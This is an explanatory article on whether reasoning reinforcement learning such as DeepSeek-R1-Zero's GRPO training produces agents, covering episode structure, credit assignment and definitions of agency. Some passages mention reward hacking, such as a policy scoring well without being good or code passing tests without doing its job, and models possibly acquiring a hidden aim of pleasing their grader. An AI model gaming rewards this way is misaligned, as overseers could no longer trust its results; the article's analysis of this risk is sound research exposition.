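# Does single-turn reasoning reinforcement learning train an agent?

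## How models are trained to reason on single questions

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published its training method. Both companies used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that score a system's outputs and adjust the system slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

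Reinforcement learning is also the standard way to train agents. A program learning to play a video game or steer a robot acts, receives new information about its surroundings and acts again, and it ends up with behaviour that reliably brings about particular outcomes. In DeepSeek's training, by contrast, the model received one problem, wrote one answer and got a score, and the attempt ended. Whether this produces an agent or only a model that is better at answering questions depends on details of the procedure.

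### From text predictor to policy

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run a large body of writing through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

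Much of that text was mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore thinks that the base model had already been trained on many worked solutions and could produce plausible attempts of its own. On this view, the later reinforcement learning mostly finds the good attempts and makes them more frequent, so a trait of the finished model that someone credits to the reward may have come from the base model.

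Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, which is a rule that gives the probability of each next output given what came before. The model's weights determine this rule, so changing the weights changes the policy.

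An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the *reward*, the number that scores the attempt. The *grader* is the process that assigns this number, and it can use an answer key, a set of code tests or another model. A *chain of thought* is the text that the model writes for itself before its final answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. A *turn* is one complete output of the model, after which control passes to a user, a tool or another system.

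In reasoning reinforcement learning (RL), an episode has a single turn, in which the model writes a chain of thought and an answer to one question. It earns a reward if the answer is correct. An episode of agentic RL has several turns, and the model receives observations from outside itself between them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, step by step

The cleanest published example of reasoning reinforcement learning (RL) is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built alongside R1. Developers usually train a model on many human-written examples of good answers before starting RL. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero and applied RL directly to the base model.

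A training step begins with questions whose answers DeepSeek can check by rule, such as competition mathematics problems or programming tasks. DeepSeek puts each question in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning first and then the answer, each between its own pair of markers, but no instructions on how to reason.

The model then answers the same question several times. DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question. The model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. One may set up an equation, another may try small cases, and a third may make a mistake in the second line.

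Next, the grader scores each answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final result with the answer key, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. The reward also depends partly on whether the output follows the template. It does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky correct guess after a bad argument gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

A raw score says little by itself, since a correct answer to an easy question is no great achievement. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore compares each answer with the others in its group. If the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

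Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gives eight answers, all in the right format, and two are correct. A correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0. The format reward is the same for all eight, so it cancels out. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

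A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are correct. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. The model therefore learns from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

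The last part of the step changes the weights. For each answer, the algorithm divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the old one. It multiplies this ratio by the answer's advantage, averages the results over the group, and moves the weights in the direction that increases the average. Answers with an advantage of +1.73 become more probable, and those with −0.58 become less probable. Clipping and a penalty keep the change small. Clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio further in the favoured direction once it has passed a set limit, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek then discards the answers and repeats the process with new questions. It used 32 questions and 512 answers in each step, and ran 10,400 steps.

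GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output, so every token in a correct answer gets the same +1.73, including those in false starts. Training favors habits that help over those that merely happened to be present only after many thousands of answers. Formally, one can describe such an output as one action or as thousands. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, tries to assign credit more precisely by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the remaining reward from any point in a partial answer. DeepSeek considers that prediction very hard to make when the only reward comes at the end, and GRPO omits this network.

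### What the training changed

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. DeepSeek's first account, in January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0%, and a later revision gave the higher figure. Even by the lower figure, the model gained 55 percentage points from training with a reward based only on results and format.

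The answers also grew much longer during training, and the model more often went back over its steps, checked results and switched to another approach when one failed. The reward had no term for these habits, but they presumably helped to produce correct answers, so the updates made them more common.

R1-Zero, however, mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought and was weak at following general instructions. For R1, the model it released for wider use, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in next-token prediction on chosen examples. The table gives each stage's scores on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's replies to everyday requests over those of a reference model.

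| Model | Training at this stage | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable questions, straight from the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning of the base model on a small set of readable worked examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on a larger mix of reasoning and other text | 78.1 | 62.1 |
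| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions and general requests together | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Reasoning RL accounts for the 15-point gain in mathematics between Dev1 and Dev2, but it did little for everyday requests. The largest gain on everyday requests came at the end of training, when DeepSeek added general requests and scored the replies with models trained to predict which replies people prefer.

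R1 is therefore the product of several kinds of training, so a finding about R1 does not necessarily apply to reasoning RL alone. R1-Zero provides better evidence about reasoning RL, though its behavior also depends on pretraining. Neither model learned to use tools in training. DeepSeek lists R1's inability to use a search engine or a calculator among its limitations. It expected to fix this in the next version because it thought a suitable training environment would not be hard to build.

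### Correct answers and preferred answers

Before reasoning models, companies mostly used reinforcement learning to make chatbots agreeable and useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark which of several replies to the same prompt they prefer. The developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 is the standard example.

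The difference from R1-Zero is the source of the reward. An answer key gives the same score however persuasive the reply is. A reward model only estimates what people like, and a policy under long training tends to find replies that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*. DeepSeek gives this as a reason for using rules wherever it could, and it limited reinforcement learning to some hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable check. Rules cover only tasks with checkable results, which leaves out most writing and advice. They can also be hacked, because a program can pass a set of code tests without doing its job.

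The two methods also improve different things. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, human judges preferred replies from an early version, o1-preview, to those from the older GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some tasks that were mainly about language. This fits the pattern in DeepSeek's table.

Preference training and reasoning RL, however, have nearly the same episode structure. In both, the model usually receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets one score. If reasoning RL trains an agent because it is reinforcement learning, then preference training does too. Anyone who thinks reasoning RL is special has to point to something else, such as the long chain of thought, the difficulty of the problems or the amount of optimization that a reliable grader allows.

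### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI may well have trained o1 the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, as people often assume, but this is an inference. OpenAI's post attributes o1's ability to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that works on the chain of thought. It reports that o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer, and that during training the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

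The post omits most of the details needed to classify the training, including what earned a reward, which questions OpenAI used, what the algorithm was, and whether every episode consisted of a single turn. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, interprets the available hints as pointing to a simple design, in which o1 has no separate search program to explore alternatives and reinforcement learning made the model better at a kind of search within its own chain of thought. The essay also acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how o1 works. R1-Zero reached a similar AIME score with only single-turn episodes and rule-based rewards, which shows that such a recipe is sufficient for results of this kind, but not that OpenAI used it.

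OpenAI's more recent work raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2024, the headline result for single questions came from a high-school contest. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, after an unreleased model attempted about 4,000. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 were solved in full, and special cases were solved in another 27%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to an OpenAI statement reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

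A model may take many turns to answer one prompt, though. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute for a result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens, whereas the longest answer DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero was 65,536 tokens. Work on that scale could include many rounds of writing, running code and starting over.

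OpenAI has also not made public how it trained the model, and it released its prompts for only ten of the results. This secrecy was the main complaint of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that outsiders could not even tell whether the model wrote its proofs in one go or through some iterative process. The run is good evidence of how much a model can now do from a single prompt. It is close to useless as evidence about what single-turn training produces, because nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the training was single-turn.

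### Three questions

When people ask whether reasoning RL is "agentic", they may have any of these questions in mind:

- *Is the training set-up agentic?* This concerns the procedure. It depends on how many actions an episode contains, whether anything outside the model responds to them, and whether the reward depends on what they bring about.
- *Is the trained model an agent?* This concerns the product, and above all its goal-directedness, meaning its tendency to select outputs because they bring about one outcome rather than another.
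- *How easily can someone run the model as an agent?* This concerns use. A developer can write a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its proposals and feeds back the results.

The form of a model's training is not enough to tell whether the model can act as an agent, will be deployed as one, or has goals. A company could train a model only to imitate recordings of people working on their computers, with no reward and no response from any environment, and the model might still be able to book a flight. Another company could put a model through millions of episodes of agentic RL and then offer it only as a service that answers one question at a time. Single-turn episodes could also, at least in principle, leave a model with a lasting aim, such as getting a high score from its grader, that shows only when someone gives it the means to act. Success in a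 scaffold also does not prove that the model has goals.

The distinctions matter in practice because some researchers want to build AI that is very capable without being an agent. They expect a system that only answers questions to be less likely to resist correction or seek power. Scientist AI, described by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a prominent proposal for such a system. If reasoning RL only makes models better at answering questions, these researchers can use one of the most effective training methods available. If it also gives models goals, they need another source of reasoning ability or a way to remove the goals afterwards. If the models have no goals but anyone can turn one into an agent with a short program, the safety of the proposal depends less on the training than on who has access to the model and what they connect it to.

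## Whether a chain of thought is one action or many

One way to decide whether a training set-up is agentic is to count the actions in an episode. In R1-Zero's training, each episode had a single turn, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers count either the whole turn or each token as an action, depending on which formal model of the procedure they use.

### Three formal models

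Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by five parts, (S, A, p, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and r is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

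The *return* from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return. The *horizon* T is the number of actions in an episode.

In a *partially observed* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, which may leave out most of the state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) uses the example of a text adventure game. The model types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, while the rest of the game world stays hidden.

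A *contextual bandit* is a much simpler problem in which the agent sees one situation, takes one action and gets one reward, and the action doesn't affect which situation comes next. A typical example is choosing which advertisement to show a website visitor. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, and researchers call each possible action an arm. Since T = 1, there are no later rewards to discount.

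### Two descriptions of the same answer

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat a whole response as one action. The prompt is the only state, the response y ends the episode, and training maximises the expected score of the response:

J = E[r(y)], with T = 1

They call this a degenerate MDP. They reserve "agentic" for episodes with T > 1, which they model as POMDPs. In those the model can also do things such as run a search, and training maximises a sum over steps:

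J = E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)]

They call one-step training preference-based fine-tuning, but they also include training with rewards from rule-based checks, and cite DeepSeek-R1 as the example. By their definition, R1-Zero's training was not agentic.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) describes reasoning RL as a process in which each action is the next token, yₜ. The state sₜ is the prompt x plus the tokens so far, (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The transition appends yₜ to the text, and the reward comes only at the end. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, so T, the number of actions per problem, is about 23,000.

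Zhang still separates reasoning RL from agentic RL, but does so by changing what counts as an action. In agentic RL, an action is everything the model writes in one turn. One software-engineering set-up in the survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, compared with one turn and 23,000 tokens in the reasoning case. Measured in tokens rather than turns, the difference is only one of degree.

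There are practical reasons for the switch. In *Agent-R1*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider tokens a natural unit as long as an episode is one growing text. But when tools return long outputs, a developer may want to summarise or drop earlier material before the model's next turn, and the episode then no longer fits that description.

The disagreement is older than reasoning models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) first defines language generation as a POMDP over tokens, then calls the problem a contextual bandit because the discount factor is 1 and no action follows the response. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for treating the whole response as a single action because the text grows in a fully predictable way and only complete responses earn a real reward. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that a bandit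 policy maps a prompt straight to whole sentences and so doesn't capture how language models write token by token. But it mainly argues for rewards on individual tokens, which R1-Zero's training did not use.

### Why both descriptions give the same update

For the simplest training algorithm, the choice of description makes no difference at all. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, samples a response, scores it, and changes the weights to make the response more or less likely in proportion to the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the whole-response version as

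(R − b) ∇log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward on that prompt. ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest.

Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

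log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the token description, REINFORCE multiplies each token's gradient by the return from that token onward. With no discounting and one reward at the end, this return is R for every token, from the first to the last. With the same baseline, the token gradients add up to

Σₜ (R − b) ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is the whole-response formula written out. The two agree for every sampled response, not just on average.

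To see how this update affects an early token, suppose the first token commits the model to method A or method B. Method A leads to the right answer 80% of the time and method B 20%. A right answer earns a reward of 1. The model's probabilities of choosing each method, π(A) and π(B), both start at one half. They depend on two numbers called logits, one for each method, which the update can raise or lower. From this starting point, a small increase in A's logit raises log π(A) by half that increase and lowers log π(B) by the same amount.

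Right answers by method A make up 40% of all samples, and right answers by method B make up 10%. Wrong answers earn nothing and drop out. The expected gradient on A's logit is therefore

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15

This equals 0.25 × 0.6, where 0.25 is the product of the two starting probabilities and 0.6 is the gap between the success rates. One step of size 1 on both logits would raise the probability of A from 50% to about 57%.

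Token A earned no reward when the model wrote it. It became more likely because of what tends to follow it. With a discount factor of 0, where each token gets credit only for an immediate reward, token A's gradient would be zero and the model would never learn to start with the better method. So reasoning RL trains early choices for their later results, at least within one answer, whether the chain of thought is described as one action or many.

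In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that two assumptions reduce the token process to a contextual bandit: the state is just a list of past actions, and the algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens. On this view, the whole answer is a single action, and writing tokens is only a way to construct it. They also show that GRPO, without its penalty term and clipping, reduces to a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, which a checker has marked right or wrong. In their tests on school mathematics problems and a number puzzle, this simpler method did about as well as GRPO.

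Spreading credit evenly makes learning noisier, but training still reinforces each step according to how the whole answer turns out. In the toy case, which also spreads credit evenly, A gains 0.15 because it appears more often in right answers. Fine-tuning on the right answers alone would have a similar effect, since 80% of them begin with A. Samineni and colleagues think that spreading credit evenly weakens the usual premise that an agent chooses each step by its expected future return, but it takes less away from reinforcement learning than their title suggests.

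### Where the descriptions come apart

Practical algorithms add things to REINFORCE, and some of these additions force a choice of unit.

Clipping can treat a response as one action or many. It matters because developers often make several updates from the same batch of answers, and the model changes with each update. In the form of GRPO that Samineni and colleagues write out, every token has its own ratio of new to old probability and its own limit. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which clips entire responses because the reward also covers the entire response.

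Suppose one token in a correct 10,000-token answer has doubled in probability since the model wrote it, while the others have not changed. GRPO, with a typical limit, clips that token and stops reinforcing it. GSPO uses the geometric mean of every token's ratio of new to old probability, a formula given in *HISPO* (2026). That mean is about 1.00007 here, so GSPO keeps reinforcing all the tokens, including the one that doubled.

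The gap between the token-level and whole-response objectives depends on how much the model has changed. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-response one. If each token's ratio is 1 + δₜ, the ratio for the whole response is the product of these, which is close to 1 + Σδₜ when the changes are tiny. In a long chain of thought, small changes add up quickly. For 10,000 tokens that have each become 0.01% more likely, the approximation gives 2, and the true ratio is about 2.72.

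A learned critic, the second network in Proximal Policy Optimization, also requires the token description, because it estimates the value of unfinished answers. In the toy case, a perfect critic would estimate a value of 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. Choosing A then immediately gets a credit of +0.3, and choosing B gets −0.3. The expected gradient is still 0.15, with much less noise. But if the critic wrongly valued both A and B at 0.5, and the algorithm relied on it completely, the first token would get no gradient.

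In practice, critics have not been good enough to justify using them. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights on human preferences and measured how often a judge model preferred their outputs to reference texts. REINFORCE with whole responses as actions scored 70.7%, 37.9% and 55.3% in three tests. A token-level version with a learned baseline scored 70.4%, 36.4% and 52.3%, and Proximal Policy Optimization scored 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%. The outputs were summaries and short chat replies, so the result may not carry over to chains of thought hundreds of times as long. Zheng and colleagues, who train reasoning models, also leave critics out because they found no general way to make critics reliable.

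Many implementations divide an answer's update by its length, though neither the one-action nor the many-action description calls for this. Each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer is then discouraged only a tenth as strongly as each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer. Among correct answers, the short ones are reinforced more strongly per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) presents this bias as a possible reason for some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers. If so, the growth is weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned to think for longer because thinking helps.

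The two descriptions would differ most if rewards were discounted. If each token were an action and the discount factor γ were 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get about 0.00004 of the final reward, and training would favour short answers. The same γ would change nothing if the whole answer were one action. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so this difference rarely arises.

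### What a count of actions can settle

None of these choices changes the questions, the form of the answers or how they are scored against the answer key. The number of actions probably doesn't decide whether training is agentic, because if it did, a developer could turn agent training into something else just by replacing GRPO with GSPO. Counting tokens as actions is also too broad a test, because it would make preference training on two-sentence replies a many-step process.

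A boundary between turns is less arbitrary than one between tokens. Wang and Ammanabrolu point out that an environment executes a command only when the model has finished writing it, so half a command does nothing. After a complete command, something other than the model can add information that the model did not have. The condition T > 1 seems meant to capture this possibility, which depends on the environment. Counting steps cannot establish whether there is an environment, or whether the growing text should count as one. Wang and Ammanabrolu also complain that some researchers use "multi-turn" loosely, applying it to a single question that the model answers using tools.

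Zhang and colleagues also treat reasoning as part of agency, listing it among an agent's core capabilities with planning, tool use, memory, self-improvement and perception. R1-Zero's training improves one of these capabilities, but it is not agentic by their formal definition, which concerns the training procedure rather than the resulting model.

### Thoughts as actions

One can also count a chain of thought as many actions that affect only the thinker. The idea predates language models. In their work on metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as an action. Its value is how much it improves the thinker's eventual choice, minus the loss from the time it takes.

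Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, build a similar idea into the MDP. Their *thought MDP* adds thought states and thought actions. At each step the agent either acts on its environment or takes a thought action, which changes the thought state, leaves the environment as it was and earns no reward.

In language generation, environment actions are the tokens that affect how the grader scores the response, and thought actions are the tokens that do not. In R1-Zero, the environment actions are the short final answer and the markers that the format reward checks. The rest of the chain of thought consists of thought actions, so a single episode contains thousands of them.

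It is not obvious why reinforcement learning would produce thoughts at all. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in a thought MDP never thinks if the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy that took k thought actions before a useful action would receive γᵏ times the value of taking that action immediately, so it could gain by skipping the thoughts. With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, thinking does not reduce the value, but an optimal policy still has no need to think.

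Real policies are not optimal, and a second theorem covers them. If a step of policy improvement makes a policy think in a situation where it previously acted, then expected reward under the old policy must already have been higher after the thought than before it. Thinking helps when it brings out an ability that the policy has but would not otherwise use. Whether training produces thinking therefore depends on the starting policy, which fits DeepSeek's view that R1-Zero's base model could already produce plausible solutions.

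Hanna and Corrado checked this condition by asking eleven open models to add five four-digit numbers. Without help, no model got more than 7.2% right. Accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1% when the experimenters wrote the running totals into the prompt, which left each model only one addition to do. The test shows that good thoughts would raise the reward, as the theorem requires, but it doesn't show that the models could find such thoughts themselves.

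Their other experiment did include learning. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and could also output the letters A and B, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, it imitated a player that output A before heading for one corner and B before heading for the opposite one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. Agents without pretraining never learned the task. The pretrained agent learned it much faster when it could output letters than when it could not. By the end of training, it output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second.

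The agent used the letters as instructions to itself, and it learned to do so because of the reward that came later. A chain of thought can work the same way. That makes thoughts actions in the formal sense, and reinforcement learning can shape when and how a model uses them, but this doesn't mean that the model acts on anything beyond its own text.

### Long goals and world models

A theorem about world models gives another reason to care about the difference between one step and many. A *world model* here is an estimate of the transition rule, which is how likely each next state is after each action. The theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), applies to agents that try to reach a given goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of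 the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent.

They prove that if an agent meets this standard on all goals up to some depth n greater than 1, one can work out the transition probabilities from its policy alone. The error for a transition with true probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals and watch which option it pursues in each. A competent agent pursues the more likely one, so its choices reveal the probabilities. For δ = 0.5, n = 101 and a transition that happens half the time, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1.

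At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. A different method would not set one either, because Richens and colleagues prove separately that even an optimal policy for a *myopic* agent need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. A myopic agent only has to reach goals immediately after its first action.

The theorem does not imply that R1-Zero has a world model just because it takes thousands of steps per answer. Depth counts sub-goals that the agent can reliably achieve, not tokens. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which fails here because a text that only grows never returns to an earlier state. Even a perfect model of the token transitions would contain only the fact that each new token goes at the end. If the whole answer is one action, the episode resembles the myopic case, where the theorem requires no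 world model.

The theorem's condition concerns what an agent can do, regardless of how it was trained. A model trained only on single answers might still achieve long sequences of goals in some environment. If that environment met the theorem's assumptions, the model's policy would have to contain an accurate account of how the environment works. Richens and colleagues caution that this would not show that the model uses the account to plan.

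## Whether the training has an environment

A model can take thousands of steps that affect only its own text, so many definitions of an agent begin with an *environment*, meaning whatever lies outside the policy, responds to its actions and supplies its later observations. R1-Zero was trained with a set of questions and a grader, but between the question and the score, the model's only new input was its own output. It is debatable whether the questions and grader count as an environment.

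### Definitions that need an environment

The best-known definition of an agent comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A program's sensory input can be keystrokes or files, and its actions can be words on a screen. R1-Zero easily meets this definition, since it takes in a question and puts out an answer. So does a pocket calculator, which takes in "2 + 2 =" and displays 4. Russell and Norvig use the calculator as an example themselves and remark that calling it an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. They mean the word "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

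Their distinction between episodic and sequential tasks is more useful here. In an *episodic* task, the system receives one percept and performs one action, which doesn't affect later episodes. An example is a robot picking defective parts off a conveyor belt. In a *sequential* task, such as chess, a decision can affect all later ones. R1-Zero's questions are episodic relative to one another, because the answer to one doesn't affect the content of the next.

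The chapter's closest case to a single answer is a crossword puzzle. Russell and Norvig class it as sequential even though it has no opponent and no new clues arrive. Each word the solver writes limits the words that cross it, much as an early step in a chain of thought limits the later ones. They also accept that the label can depend on how someone defines the task. Medical diagnosis is episodic if the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, and sequential if the system can order tests.

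Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey that happens to share the chapter's title, ask for more. Even their weaker notion of an agent has four properties:

- autonomy, or operating without direct human intervention and with some control over one's own actions
- social ability, or communicating with other agents or people
- reactivity, or perceiving an environment and responding in time to changes in it
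- pro-activeness, or taking the initiative in pursuit of goals

R1-Zero can reasonably be called autonomous during an episode, since nobody intervenes while it writes tens of thousands of tokens. It can hardly be called reactive, because the question doesn't change while the model works.

The survey also quotes a definition of a *softbot*, or software robot, which issues commands and interprets the feedback. Some commands change the computer's state, for example by moving a file, and others only return information, such as the contents of a folder. R1-Zero had neither kind of command.

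Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, noticed that every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They therefore added a feedback condition, which requires that an autonomous agent's actions can change what it senses later. The agent must also have its own agenda and keep sensing and acting for some period. A payroll program fails because its output normally doesn't affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Even a thermostat passes, because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures next.

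R1-Zero looks like the payroll program if its whole answer counts as one action, because it receives one question, gives one answer and stops. If each token counts as an action, it looks more like the thermostat, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

### The model's own text as an environment

A mathematician who works on paper interacts with their notes, which hold intermediate results and can prompt steps the mathematician would not have taken otherwise. A language model's earlier tokens serve the same purpose. In Hanna and Corrado's addition test, models did far better when the prompt included the running totals. The totals followed from the numbers, so they were not new information in the logical sense, but the models could not use them until they appeared as text. For a reasoner with limited computing power, a note can be informative even when it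 follows from what the reasoner already had.

The argument on the other side is easiest to see in symbols. Each token depends on the weights θ, the prompt x, the text so far and a random number uₜ from the sampler:

yₜ = f(θ, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Every earlier token came about in the same way. Substituting them one after another gives the whole answer y as

y = F(θ, x, u₁, …, u_T)

Nothing else enters. With the same weights, prompt and random numbers, the model writes the same answer whatever happens in the rest of the world, apart from rounding differences between machines. If the model can call a tool, the formula needs another term, E, for the rule by which the tool replies:

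y = F(θ, x, u₁, …, u_T, E)

One way to test for an environment is to hold the model, the prompt and the random numbers fixed, change something outside the model, and see whether the text changes before the model has finished. Swapping the search engine can change what a model with a search tool writes, but no such change affects a model that answers from its own reasoning.

The random numbers used to sample tokens come from outside the model, and choosing between two equally likely methods takes in one bit. But that bit is unrelated to the problem, and the model's tokens don't affect the next random number.

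*ReAct* (2022), which introduced a widely used way of prompting models to alternate between reasoning and tool use, makes the same distinction. It treats a thought as an action that returns no observation and only adds to the text the model reads next.

The argument from the formula is weaker than it seems, because requiring an environment's output to be logically new would also exclude a Python interpreter, whose result for a simple calculation follows from the code the model wrote. The interpreter adds independence from the model's mistakes. If a model writes in its notes that 17 × 24 is 398, the error stays there until the model catches it, whereas an interpreter returns 408 whatever the model expected.

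The design of the reward also suggests that the chain of thought belongs to the model rather than to an environment. Russell and Norvig say that performance should be measured by states of the environment, not of the agent, because otherwise an agent could succeed by deluding itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reward put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so DeepSeek treated the reasoning as the model's private working. This is only a hint, because a performance measure can also leave out parts of an environment. The result of a chess game, for example, does not depend on how many pieces are left on the board.

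### Where the boundary falls

Both sides agree on what happens during an episode but disagree about which parts of it belong to the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can say whether a system has agency without first choosing a frame of reference. It starts from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It then argues that each condition depends on a choice that the facts about the system don't settle.

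One of their examples of a boundary, which goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Another example is a learning program built on a neural network, whose boundary can include the random-number generator and the whole network, or only the network's last few layers.

It is similarly hard to say whether a fixed policy adapts. It gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive, but it always treats the same input in the same way. R1-Zero's policy was fixed during every episode, because its weights changed only after the grader had scored the answers.

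At least three boundaries make sense for R1-Zero:

- *Around the weights alone.* The growing text is then outside, and every token changes what the policy reads next. Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition holds thousands of times per answer.
- *Around the weights, the sampler and the model's own text.* One question goes in and one answer comes out, as with the payroll program.
- *Around the whole training program, including the algorithm that updates the weights.* This larger system answers questions for 10,400 steps, receives scores and changes its behaviour in response. It does have an environment, but the system itself exists only during training. What DeepSeek released was the policy.

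The boundary can also include tools. If it includes a Python interpreter, a model that uses the interpreter becomes a closed system with a built-in calculator.

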